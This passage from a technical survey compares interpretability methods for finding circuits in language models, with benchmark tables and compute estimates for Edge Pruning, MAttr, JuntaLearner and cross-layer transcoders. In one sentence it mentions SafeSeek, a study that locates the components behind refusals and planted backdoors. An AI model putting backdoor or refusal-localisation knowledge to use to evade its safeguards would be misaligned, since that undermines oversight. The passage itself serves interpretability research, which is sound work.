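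The best of ten circuits might produce the right logit difference by chance. Wu and Barez tested this on astronomy questions by choosing the best of ten random circuits. The chosen circuits scored near 0.2 until they had more than 50,000 edges, so luck does not explain the results at 5,000. Averaging each edge's score over the paraphrases did not help, perhaps because it lowers the scores of edges that matter only for the original wording. A circuit score of 0.4 still leaves most of the gap unexplained, and explaining the model's answer more fully may take many more edges.

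### How the methods rank

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that compares circuit-finding methods on the same prompts and models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B. It measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and summarises the curve with two numbers. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, so it is higher for circuits that do the task well. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a perfect match to the full model, so lower is better.

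On the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, gradient-based attribution and learned masks did best at locating circuits. Wu and Barez chose EAP-IG because it was the most effective method on this benchmark.

Zhang and Wang later ran their correction on six of the benchmark's combinations of model and task, none of which used Llama-3.1 8B. The table gives the CMD:

| Model and task | EAP | EAP-IG | Second-order, five steps |
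|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, indirect objects | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.025 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, indirect objects | 0.041 | 0.019 | 0.018 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, simple multiple choice | 0.086 | 0.070 | 0.027 |
| Gemma-2 2B, indirect objects | 0.045 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| Gemma-2 2B, simple multiple choice | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.051 |
| Gemma-2 2B, school science | 0.037 | 0.043 | 0.017 |

The second-order correction gave the best match in five of the six cases. EAP-IG gave a worse match than plain EAP on all three Gemma tasks, although it takes several times as many passes. EAP-IG's CPR was higher than EAP's in all six cases, so the ranking depends heavily on the measure. On Gemma's indirect-object task, EAP-IG's CPR was 3.29, so its circuits averaged more than three times the full model's logit difference. Such circuits leave out the parts of the model that reduce the logit difference, so they do the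 task better than the full model but describe that model less accurately.

Researchers also entered new methods in a 2025 competition on the same benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several sets of scores and filtering out components with unstable contributions worked particularly well. Both approaches require extra compute for repeated scoring, but the amount is manageable because each round takes only a few passes.

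## Learning which edges to keep

A gradient score rates an edge as if the rest of the model stayed intact, but the edges in a circuit have to work while nearly all the others are corrupted. Learned-mask methods search under those conditions by running the model with many edges partly corrupted at once while an optimiser adjusts the mask on each edge.

### How Edge Pruning works

Edge Pruning, the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, freezes the model's weights and trains only the masks. If $y_j$ is a component's output in the current run and $\tilde{y}_j$ is its output on the corrupted prompt, then component $i$ computes

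$$y_i = f_i\left(\sum_{j<i} \bigl[z_{ji}\,y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\,\tilde{y}_j\bigr]\right)$$

where $z_{ji}$ is the mask on the edge from $j$ to $i$, and $j = 0$ stands for the embedding. A mask of 1 leaves the edge alone and a mask of 0 patches it. A mask of 0.3 blends the two, which would make no sense in a finished circuit but lets the output change smoothly with the mask, so a backward pass can compute a gradient for every edge.

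Each training step works like this:

1. Run the unmodified model on a batch of corrupted prompts and save every component's output. Run it on the clean prompts to get the distributions that the circuit should match.
2. Draw a random value for each mask.
3. Run the clean prompts again with the blended inputs and measure the KL divergence from the full model.
4. Add a penalty for keeping too many edges.
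5. Run backward and let Adam update the masks.

The random draw deals with a problem of rounding. A mask trained directly could settle at 0.4, and the circuit might stop working when the mask becomes 0 or 1. Edge Pruning instead trains a parameter $a$ for each edge and computes the mask from $a$ and a uniform random number $u$:

$$s = \sigma\!\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\ln\tfrac{u}{1-u} + a\right), \qquad z = \min(1, \max(0,\; 1.2\,s - 0.1))$$

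The last step stretches the range slightly beyond 0 and 1, then clips values outside 0 and 1 to the nearer of the two, which puts many draws at exactly 0 or 1. With $a = 0$, about 95% of draws fall between 0 and 1. With $a = -3$, 71% are exactly 0. An edge that is being removed from the circuit is therefore fully patched for most of its training.

The penalty is $\lambda_1(t - \rho) + \lambda_2(t - \rho)^2$, where $\rho$ is the current fraction of removed edges and $t$ is the target. Gradient ascent adjusts $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, so the penalty's weight increases as long as $\rho$ is below $t$. On GPT-2 Small, $t$ rises from 0 over the first 2,500 of 3,000 steps. Runs tend to end with $\rho$ slightly below $t$, so Bhaskar and colleagues often set $t$ above 1. No circuit can reach that target, so the penalty continues to favor removing edges.

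High sparsities were hard to reach by training edge masks alone. Bhaskar and colleagues added a mask for each component and multiplied it into all of that component's outgoing edges, so that the optimiser could remove an unneeded head at once. After training, the code averages all the masks, uses the average as the fraction of edges to keep, and searches for the rounding threshold that keeps that fraction. The threshold usually fell between 0.2 and 0.8.

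All the masks change together, so an edge's gradient depends on which other edges the search has mostly removed. Once the masks have cut off a head, the edges of its backup head start to matter and their gradients can grow. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* says that optimisation tends to beat heuristic searches because it selects edges jointly.

### Why memory rises

As in ACDC, every query, key, value and MLP can have a different input, which here is its own mixture of all the earlier outputs. The code therefore has to keep those outputs in a list and add them up again for each receiver. Bhaskar and colleagues call this list a disentangled residual stream.

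The table estimates what this takes for one 64-token prompt at 16 bits. The column for copied lists applies if the code copies the whole list at each layer and keeps every copy for the backward pass, as plain concatenation would.

| Model | Sender outputs, clean and corrupted | Mixed inputs of all receivers | Copied lists | Mixing FLOPs ÷ forward-pass FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.03 GB | 0.04 GB | 0.09 GB | 0.2 |
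| Llama-3-8B | 1.1 GB | 1.6 GB | 8.6 GB | 0.8 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 2.2 GB | 3.2 GB | 21 GB | 1.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 10.9 GB | 16 GB | 215 GB | 4.6 |

The last column compares the multiplications and additions in the mixtures with those in an ordinary forward pass. Mixing adds little arithmetic in GPT-2 Small, but in Llama-3-70B it would take more than four times as much as the forward pass itself. The backward pass would roughly double the mixing work again to compute gradients for the masks and the senders.

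The edge masks for Llama-3.2-1B, with their gradients and Adam averages, take only about 6 MB. Yet Wei and colleagues could not fit this model on a 24 GB GPU once they switched on edge masks in DiscoGP, and for some models that did fit they had to cut the batch to one or two examples. DiscoGP, introduced in *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024), learns masks for individual weights as well as edges, then deletes whatever no longer connects to both the input and the output. Wei and colleagues report that memory use grows with the number of edges. That would happen if the code stored each edge's weighted contribution separately before adding them, which for Llama-3.2-1B would take 1.6 GB per token at 16 bits. A matrix product adds the contributions as it goes, so it needs memory only for the senders' outputs and the receivers' inputs.

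To reduce memory use, Wei and colleagues dropped the long-range edges into attention heads, which let them run every model they tried on 48 GB GPUs. The original method had needed both 48 GB and 80 GB GPUs. Another option, untested at this scale, would be to keep the head outputs narrow, as gradient methods can, and rebuild the full-width versions one layer at a time. In CodeLlama-13B, the rebuilding would take about as much arithmetic as the mixing does.

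### Timing against ACDC and EAP

Bhaskar and colleagues timed three methods on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, using one H100 for each run. Each circuit omitted 96.6% of the edges, keeping about 1,100.

| Method | 200 examples | 400 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC, time | 18,783 s | 40,759 s | not run |
| ACDC, KL divergence | 0.92 | 0.88 | not run |
| EAP, time | 21 s | 43 s | 12,260 s |
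| EAP, KL divergence | 3.47 | 3.66 | 3.78 |
| Edge Pruning, time | 2,756 s | 2,931 s | 3,042 s |
| Edge Pruning, KL divergence | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

Guessing at random between the two names gives a divergence of 0.69, so only Edge Pruning's circuits did better than chance. With 200 examples, Edge Pruning took about 130 times as long as EAP and a seventh as long as ACDC.

With 100,000 examples, Edge Pruning was four times faster than EAP because it always trains for 3,000 steps of 32 examples, or 96,000 in all. It uses each example 480 times when the data set has 200, and most examples once when it has 100,000. EAP goes through the data set once, so its time grows in proportion to the number of examples. At these speeds, the two methods would take the same time with about 25,000 examples.

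The reversal matters less in practice than it appears to in the table. EAP took about 0.12 seconds per example and Edge Pruning took 0.03, even though EAP needs fewer passes per example. The difference probably comes from batching and other details of the code. EAP's circuits also got no better with more data, so there was no reason to give it 100,000 examples. The accuracy gap is the stronger result, though the comparison used plain EAP and not its more accurate successors.

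The size of that gap depends on the task. On a version of the indirect-object task with a single sentence template, and on choosing between "he" and "she", Edge Pruning was about as faithful as the other methods until the circuits became very sparse. With 30 templates, it matched ACDC's faithfulness with 2.65 times fewer edges. It also recovered the exact circuits of two tiny transformers that researchers had compiled from known programs.

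The edges selected vary with the random start. Over 12 runs on each of three tasks, sparsity and faithfulness hardly changed, but two circuits for the same task typically shared only 50% to 70% of the edges found in either.

### Two circuits in CodeLlama-13B

Bhaskar and colleagues then ran the method on CodeLlama-13B, a model more than 100 times larger than GPT-2 Small. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". They searched for a circuit once with prompts that gave an instruction and once with few-shot prompts, which showed three solved examples, to see whether the model solves the task the same way in both cases.

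Each search used 32 H100s for about 35 hours, or 1,120 GPU-hours, and 600 GB of RAM. The weights were stored in 16-bit precision and fully sharded, meaning each GPU held a slice of every layer and fetched the rest as needed. Sharding does not split the activations of a single prompt, so Bhaskar and colleagues also saved memory by using gradient checkpointing, a batch size of 1, and a maximum length of 64 tokens for instruction prompts and 72 for few-shot prompts.

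The run had 6,000 steps, so each step took about 21 seconds. If a batch size of 1 means one prompt on each GPU, the arithmetic for the whole run, including the mixing, comes to about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. An H100 at the speed assumed earlier would finish that in about two hours. By this estimate, nearly all of the 1,120 GPU-hours went to something other than arithmetic, such as moving data within and between processors, and better code could probably greatly reduce the GPU-hours needed. The earlier estimate of 280 H100-hours for ACDC on this model is not a fair comparison, because it assumes full speed and only 5,000 tokens.

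| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy, instruction | Accuracy, few-shot | Same answer as model, instruction | Same answer as model, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction circuit | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% | 90.00% | 79.00% |
| Few-shot circuit | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% | 84.50% | 91.25% |
| Edges in both | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% | 79.75% | 72.50% |

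Each circuit used less than 0.04% of the model's edges and came within three percentage points of the model's accuracy on its own type of prompt. The circuits matched the model's answers less closely than these accuracies suggest. The instruction circuit gave a different answer from the model on one prompt in ten, but its accuracy was only 2.75 points lower because some of its answers were right where the model's were wrong.

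Two random circuits of these sizes would share fewer than one edge on average, so the 653 shared edges are good evidence of common mechanisms. The circuits share 35% of the edges found in either. Some of the difference between them could be chance, because repeated searches for the *same* task on GPT-2 Small shared only 50% to 70%, and the 13-billion-parameter study reports only one circuit for each prompt type. But few-shot accuracy fell from 87.25% to 68.25% when only the shared edges remained, so the few-shot task also depends on other edges.

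Bhaskar and colleagues also tried to interpret a small part of the few-shot circuit. In an expression of the form "a and b", head 16 in layer 8 attends from the operator "and" to the token just before it, which is the value of a. Head 24 in layer 10 attends from b to the operator, and an edge carries the first head's output into the second head's value input. Together, the two heads can gather a, the operator and b at one position, which is enough to compute the result.

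The attention pattern stays the same when the left side is a nested expression that the model has not yet evaluated. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that the model may guess the value of the left side, continue, and check the guess later, which would let it do sequential steps in parallel. They have not tested this by intervening on the heads, and they have not worked out what the rest of the circuit does.

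They propose running a fast method such as EAP first, then training masks only on the edges it keeps. This would reduce both the mixing and the memory use, but EAP could discard an edge the circuit needs, which is the usual risk of a staged search.

### One training run for every circuit size

Each Edge Pruning run produces a circuit of one size, so a different size requires another run. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) introduces MAttr, a method that avoids these repeated runs and has no sparsity penalty. At each training step, MAttr picks a random budget $k$ and sets the mask of an edge with score $S_e$ to $\sigma(S_e + c_k)$, choosing the constant $c_k$ so that all the masks add up to $k$. Edges with high scores stay mostly on even when the budget is small. After training, the scores rank all the edges, and a researcher can cut the ranking at any point to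 get a circuit of that size.

For heads and MLPs, older mask methods took about 50 times as much compute to produce the same range of circuit sizes. The single ranking seems to lose little, because the older methods' circuits were almost nested. On average, 90% to 97% of the components in a smaller circuit also appeared in the larger ones.

MAttr also shows that masks are closely related to gradient scores, since its first training step gives, on average, a weighted form of integrated gradients. The later steps improve on this. On heads and MLPs, MAttr's average circuit performance ratio (CPR) was 2.06, compared with 1.33 when Arora and colleagues switched the learning off and 1.30 for integrated gradients with ten steps.

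On edges, MAttr trained for 5,000 steps with one backward pass each. For Llama-3.1-8B and 64-token prompts, that is roughly a minute of arithmetic on an H100 at full speed, although a real run would take much longer. These are the CPRs for that model:

| Task | EAP-IG | Edge Pruning | MAttr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 1.94 | 2.18 | 7.83 |
| Addition | 0.89 | 2.13 | 5.81 |
| Subtraction | 1.01 | 3.43 | 7.56 |
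| Simple multiple choice | 1.06 | 3.04 | 7.84 |
| School science, easier | 1.44 | 3.94 | 9.19 |
| School science, harder | 1.28 | 3.76 | 8.89 |
| Average over 12 pairs of model and task | 1.56 | 2.53 | 6.59 |

A circuit that behaved like the model at every size would score about 1. MAttr's circuits for indirect objects averaged nearly eight times the model's logit difference. Arora and colleagues trained the masks to maximise the logit difference, which rewards the kind of overshooting seen in EAP-IG's circuits for Gemma. Edge Pruning originally minimised KL divergence, which penalises overshooting.

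Arora and colleagues also measured how often circuits ranked the right answer above the wrong one, giving small circuits more weight. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, Edge Pruning scored 0.56 and EAP-IG scored 0.90. Masks trained for one sparsity are evidently a poor guide to which edges to keep at another, so Edge Pruning is at a disadvantage in any test that covers many circuit sizes.

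Learning masks for whole components takes much less memory than learning them for edges, because all the receivers can then share one residual stream again. *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trains on-or-off masks for attention heads and neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to locate the parts responsible for refusals and planted backdoors.

### Learning over sets of heads

In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) look for heads that matter in combination. When a model loses one head, others can compensate. In GPT-2 Small, patching the heads that normally copy the right name had an effect of only 0.14 on the logit difference, while patching their backups had an effect of 0.74. When the researchers held later heads at their clean values to prevent compensation, the order reversed, with an effect of 1.16 for the main heads and 0.60 for the backups.

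JuntaLearner gives each head a trainable score. At each step it adds random noise to the scores, selects the $k$ highest and patches those heads together. It tests several sets this way on the same prompts, then raises the scores of heads in the sets that did the most damage. Each head is always either patched or not when the model runs, and the gradient comes from a smooth approximation of the selection. On Llama-3.1-8B, $k$ falls from 142 to 71, 43, 21 and finally 7. Large sets include a head together with its backup, and smaller sets help to separate useful heads from those that were only selected alongside them. The final ranking adds up each head's gradients over the whole run, with a cap on the influence of any single step.

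Scoring every subset of $M$ heads would take on the order of $2^M$ forward passes, which is a 309-digit number for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B. Patching the heads one at a time on $N$ pairs of prompts takes $M \times N$ forward passes. JuntaLearner takes $T \times B \times P$ forward and backward passes, for $T$ steps with $B$ sets and $P$ prompt pairs in each. $T$, $B$ and $P$ don't have to grow with the number of heads.

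On the slowest Llama-3.1-8B task, training JuntaLearner took 14 to 16 minutes, while single-head patching took 97. JuntaLearner was four to seven times faster in all the timed runs on this model, but two to eight times slower on GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-1.7B, which have so few heads that patching them all takes seconds to minutes. Llama-3-70B has five times as many heads as the 8B model, and each pass takes about nine times the compute. Single-head patching would therefore take about 44 times as long on the larger model, and JuntaLearner about nine times as long if the same number of steps were enough. Nobody has tested this, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues already allowed more steps on Llama-3.1-8B than on the smaller models.

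They judged the rankings by "kill", "net" and faithfulness. Kill is the share of the task's logit difference that patching the circuit removes. Net is kill minus the average damage the same patch does to other tasks. Faithfulness has its usual meaning. Each score below is an average over circuit sizes and then over 15 combinations of model and task. The average over sizes gives more weight to small circuits, with no credit for overshooting.

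| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Single-head patching | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| MAttr | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner scores about the same as single-head patching on average, so its main benefit is speed on large models. The tuned scores are higher, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues chose each setting using the same score that the table reports, after trying 158 configurations on Llama-3.1-8B alone. Each run takes up to 16 minutes, so those runs would take up to about 40 hours, far longer than patching every head.

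Learning over sets seems to help on Llama-3.1-8B, where the single setting beat all the attribution baselines on all three measures when results were pooled over five tasks. Starting with large sets also worked better than training on one head at a time. Holding later heads at their clean values lowered all three scores on Llama, although it had corrected the ranking in the GPT-2 example, and the setting for Llama leaves this step out.

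Vaidyanathan and colleagues also compared their circuits with MAttr's on the benchmark of Mueller and colleagues, this time including MLPs. They scored each circuit as 1 minus the circuit-model distance, so a perfect match scores 1, and summed the scores over 12 combinations of model and task. JuntaLearner scored 9.1 out of a possible 12, and MAttr scored 1.0. But MAttr's faithfulness rose earlier as circuits grew, so it is better for finding a very small circuit that can do the task, even though its larger circuits overshoot.

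JuntaLearner ranks components but does not find the edges between them. It could replace single-head tests as the first stage of an edge search, with less risk of discarding a head that has a backup. If it selected 100 heads in Llama-3.1-8B and a researcher kept all the MLPs, about 22,000 of the 1.6 million edges would remain to be tested.

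## Training sparse features for circuit tracing

A head or an MLP usually does many unrelated jobs, so a researcher who finds one in a circuit still has to work out what it contributes to the task. Feature circuits use smaller units that are easier to label, such as a feature that is active on text about Texas. To find these features, researchers first have to train a dictionary, an additional network that learns them from the model's activations. The training takes the same compute whether they later trace one prompt or a million, and in a large model it takes far more than tracing any single prompt.

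### SAEs, transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes the activation vector $x$ at one place in the model and tries to rebuild it from a few entries of a large dictionary. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, write it as

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder computes one number for each feature, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of these numbers to zero. The decoder holds one vector per feature and adds up the vectors of the features that remain active. Training reduces the squared error between $\hat{x}$ and $x$ while penalizing too many active features.

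A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it reads the input of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output, so it can take the MLP's place in the analysis. The influence of one SAE feature on another passes through the MLP's nonlinear neurons, so researchers can only estimate it with gradients or measure it by patching. Transcoders make circuits easier to trace because one feature's effect on the input to a later feature is linear once the attention patterns and the divisors in layer normalisation are fixed. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) introduced a way to trace circuits with transcoders and applied it to models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

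A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) lets each feature write to later layers too. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained CLTs at Anthropic for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. If $a^{k}$ holds the active features that read from layer $k$, the CLT predicts the MLP output of layer $\ell$ as

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, a^{k}$$

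Each pair of layers in this sum needs its own decoder matrix. In a model with L layers, a feature in the first layer writes to L outputs, a feature in the second writes to L − 1, and a feature in the last writes to one. The number of decoder blocks is therefore

$$L + (L-1) + \dots + 1 = \frac{L(L+1)}{2}$$

A set of ordinary transcoders, one per layer, has only L decoder blocks. For 80 layers, that is 80 blocks against 3,240.

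Both designs have L encoder blocks. If M is the total number of features in all layers and d is the width of the residual stream, each block has (M/L) × d parameters, which gives these totals:

$$N_{\text{transcoders}} = 2Md, \qquad N_{\text{CLT}} = Md\,\frac{L+3}{2}$$

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has (L + 3)/4 times as many parameters as a set of per-layer transcoders with the same total number of features, where L is the number of layers in the model. The ratio is about 7 for a model with 26 layers and 21 for a model with 80.

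### The compute for training a CLT

Training a dictionary takes about 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, the usual count when weights are updated. Ameisen and colleagues published estimates for two of Google's Gemma 2 models, assuming that an H100 runs at half its maximum speed, or 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. The earlier estimates for ACDC use the same rate. The last row of the table extends the formula to a model with the shape of Llama-3-70B. This extrapolation doesn't come from Anthropic.

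| Model | Layers × width | Features | Tokens | CLT parameters | 6 × parameters × tokens | Anthropic's estimate | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 × 2,304 | 2 million | 1 billion | 67 billion | 4.0 × 10²⁰ | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 × 3,584 | 5 million | 3 billion | 403 billion | 7.3 × 10²¹ | 6.9 × 10²¹ | 3,844 |
| 80-layer model | 80 × 8,192 | 10 million | 3 billion | 3.4 trillion | 6.1 × 10²² | none | 34,000 |

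The formula gives totals about 5% above Anthropic's. Counting only the decoders gives 3.7 × 10²⁰ and 6.9 × 10²¹, so the gap may come from how Anthropic treated the encoders.

Training features for the 9-billion-parameter model takes 18 times as much compute as for the 2-billion-parameter model, because it uses 2.5 times as many features and 3 times as many tokens, and the model is about 1.6 times as wide and as deep. Researchers choose the number of features and tokens, and 10 million features may be too few for a model with 70 billion parameters. Anthropic's largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and trained on about 16 billion tokens. With that many features and tokens, the 80-layer estimate would rise 16-fold, to more than 540,000 H100-hours.

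Even the lower estimate of 34,000 H100-hours is about twice the 15,400 that an ACDC search over every edge of Llama-3-70B would take. But the ACDC search covers one task at one threshold, while researchers can use a trained CLT on any prompt.

Memory is a harder limit. At 16 bits, 3.4 trillion parameters take 6.8 TB, and the gradients and Adam's running averages add another 41 TB at 32 bits. Storing all this would take about 600 GPUs with 80 GB each, not counting activations. Ordinary transcoders with the same 10 million features would have 164 billion parameters and take about 1,600 H100-hours to train. Researchers could also train them one layer at a time, since each layer's transcoder would need about 29 GB, which fits on one GPU. A CLT can't be split this way because features from many layers jointly predict each MLP output.

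### Whether CLTs are worth the extra parameters

Ameisen and colleagues argue that cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) make up for their extra decoders by needing far fewer features. With equal training compute, they found that CLTs did better than ordinary transcoders on some measures and about as well on others. Their code didn't skip the work for inactive features, and doing so would have favoured CLTs further.

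Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) need fewer features than ordinary transcoders because models often repeat information across layers. The residual stream tends to grow in magnitude from layer to layer, so a model has to keep amplifying any information that later layers use. Ordinary transcoders need a separate feature for this in every layer, while a CLT can use one feature that writes to all of them. On a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks for Copenhagen's country, the graph from ordinary transcoders contained a seven-step chain of only Copenhagen features. The CLT's graph had features in the first layer in place of that chain.

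The CLT's shorter graph can also omit real steps. Part of the graph from ordinary transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other over several layers, and the CLT's graph left this out. If the model works that way, the shorter graph is easier to read but less accurate.

It's also unclear whether the equal-cost result holds for much deeper models. Anthropic's published comparisons use the 18-layer research model, which has 17 MLPs, so a CLT has five times as many parameters per feature. To break even, it needs to do the same job with a fifth of the features. At 80 layers, it would need to do so with about one twenty-first, unless the code skips inactive features. Deeper models may have more redundancy across layers, which would help, but nobody has published this comparison at 80 layers.

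### CLT-Forge and the practical costs

*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit et al., 2026) describes an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) and reports a full run on Llama-3.2-1B. The CLT has 65,536 features in each of 16 layers. Training it on 300 million tokens took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 GPU-hours.

By the formula above, this CLT has about 20 billion parameters, 16 times as many as the model it describes. Training it should take about 20 H100-hours at the assumed speed, but the real run took nearly seven times as long. At the real run's efficiency, training a CLT for the 80-layer model would take about 230,000 H100-hours instead of 34,000.

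#### Feature sharding

Ordinary data-parallel training keeps a full copy of the network on every GPU. With gradients and Adam's averages, a copy of this CLT would take roughly 286 GB, more than three times what an H100 holds. CLT-Forge instead divides the features among the GPUs, which comes to about 36 GB each. Every GPU receives the same activations and computes what its features contribute to each MLP output. The GPUs then exchange and sum these contributions. Anthropic uses the same arrangement.

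The disadvantage is network traffic. A CLT predicts all the layers' outputs at once, which according to Ameisen and colleagues multiplies the bandwidth used per GPU by the number of layers in the model. In the 80-layer example, the predictions for a batch of 4,096 tokens would take up 5.4 GB at 16 bits. If 600 GPUs shared the arithmetic, it would take about 0.28 seconds per batch. The GPUs would also have to combine those 5.4 GB at each of more than 700,000 steps, which could easily take longer than the arithmetic.

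#### Sparse decoding

Only a small fraction of features are active on any token, but a dense matrix product multiplies every decoder vector, including those of inactive features. Sparse decoding looks up and adds only the active features' vectors. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that this could in principle reduce a CLT's FLOPs by a factor of up to half the number of layers. At the full factor of 40, the 80-layer estimate would fall from 34,000 to about 850 H100-hours.

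The gain in running time is much smaller because GPUs handle dense products far faster than scattered lookups. In Draye and colleagues' tests, sparse decoding was faster only when fewer than about 100 features were active in a dictionary 32 times as wide as the residual stream. That break-even point is 100 of 65,536 features, so the sparse version took about 650 times as long per multiplication. With a dictionary 8 times as wide as the residual stream, the break-even point was about 20 features. CLT-Forge therefore starts with dense products and switches to sparse decoding once enough features have become inactive. In the Llama-3.2-1B run, the number of active features fell below 100 about a third of the way through training.

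McDougall and colleagues also used sparse code for Gemma Scope 2, a set of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models. They report that the effective FLOPs of their CLTs grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers rather than its square. The parameter count still grew with the square, so they had to split the decoders across many devices.

McDougall and colleagues saved more time by starting each CLT from ordinary transcoders they had already trained. Different layers often have features for the same concept, so joining the transcoders directly gave many duplicates. To avoid this, they went through the layers in order, and each time they chose a feature, they ruled out the most similar features in later layers. The combined dictionary began with many active features per token, and training reduced the number to the target over 50,000 steps.

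#### Storing activations

Researchers train a dictionary on the model's activations, which they can compute during training or save to disk in advance. They can reuse saved activations for several runs and shuffle them easily. Ameisen and colleagues found that training without shuffling the tokens gave significantly worse results.

Saving the activations for the Llama-3.2-1B run would have taken about 20 TB. Draye and colleagues reduced this to about 4 TB by rounding the numbers to 8 bits and compressing the files. These figures are approximate, because the best compression ratio they report is 3.6, which would leave 5.5 TB. Rounding added a reconstruction error of 12.5%, which is a lot for data that the CLT is supposed to reproduce. Draye and colleagues do not report how much this error affected the finished features.

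The 20 TB corresponds to one 16-bit vector per layer for each token. Storing activations in the same way for 3 billion tokens from the 80-layer model would take 3,900 TB. At that size, computing the activations during training looks more practical than storing them. One forward pass over all the tokens would take about 230 H100-hours, less than 1% of the estimate for training the CLT with dense products.

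### Tracing one prompt

Once the dictionaries exist, researchers can build an attribution graph, which shows how the active features on one prompt influence each other and the output. Ameisen and colleagues compute it like this:

1. Run the model on the prompt. Save the attention patterns, the normalisation divisors and the active features. Whatever part of an MLP's output the features fail to reproduce becomes an error node.
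2. Choose a target, which is either an output token or an active feature. Run a backward pass from the target's input, treating the attention patterns and divisors as constants and blocking the paths through the MLPs.
3. Multiply the resulting gradients by the decoder vectors of all earlier active features. This gives every edge into the target.
4. Repeat for the next target.

If a source feature $s$ has activation $a_s$ and writes the vector $d_{s,\ell}$ to layer $\ell$, its edge to target $t$ is

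$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} d_{s,\ell}^{\top}\, g_{t,\ell}$$

where $g_{t,\ell}$ is the gradient at the source's token position. This resembles the EAP score, but EAP measures each edge's effect on the final output, so one backward pass is enough for all of them. An attribution graph measures the direct effect on each feature separately, so every feature needs its own pass. In exchange, the edges are exact as long as the attention patterns and divisors stay fixed. The graph doesn't explain why a head attends to a particular token.

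The number of passes grows with the length of the prompt. Anthropic's largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an average of 235 active features per token. At that rate, a 64-token prompt has about 15,000 active features. For a model like Llama-3-70B, 15,000 ordinary backward passes over the prompt would take 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, or about four and a half minutes on an H100. The actual work should be much less because the passes skip the MLPs and don't recompute the attention patterns. The remaining matrices, which carry values through the attention heads, have about 6 billion of the model's 70 billion parameters, so the total falls to around 23 seconds of arithmetic.

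Storage grows faster than the number of passes. A table of edges between all pairs of 15,000 features takes 0.9 GB at 32 bits per edge, but the corresponding table for a 1,000-token prompt would take about 220 GB.

#### Building only the important part

Most active features have little influence on the output, so researchers can save computation by building the graph adaptively. They first compute the edges into the output tokens. Then they estimate which features most influence the output through the edges found so far, run backward passes from those features, and update the estimates, repeating until they reach a chosen number of features. A limit of 7,500 features would halve the number of passes for the 64-token prompt and reduce it by 97% for the 1,000-token prompt. The graph could miss a feature whose influence runs only through intermediate features that appear weak.

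Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, an open-source version of the method, and tested it on models with up to 14 billion parameters. Earlier open-source work on feature circuits had stopped at 2 billion. The library keeps the decoders on disk and loads them only when needed, so tracing takes about as much GPU memory as the model alone. They recommend at least 15 GB for Gemma 2 2B and up to 40 GB for larger models. The version they describe requires the whole model to fit on one GPU, and a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits would need 140 GB for its weights alone.

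Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used this library on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The experiments can run with as little as 40 GB of GPU memory, but they run much faster with more. Together, they took about one GPU-day on an NVIDIA H200 with 140 GB of memory. That figure excludes training the transcoders, which takes the most compute, because Hanna and colleagues had already trained them. Hanna and Ameisen recommend 3 TB of disk space.

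Long prompts remain a problem even with small models. *CodeCircuit* (2026) reports a limit of 8,192 features for graphs of Gemma 2 2B on a single GPU, with backward passes in batches of 64. Its pipeline skipped prompts longer than 550 characters, and many ordinary program functions are longer than that.

### Placing SAEs at only a few layers

A feature circuit can skip most layers. The usual approach places three SAEs in each layer, for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream, or 240 for an 80-layer model. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* describes circuits that use only four SAEs, placed about ten layers apart in the residual stream. Later layers receive all their input through the residual stream, so a circuit with enough features at each of these points can carry all the information the task needs.

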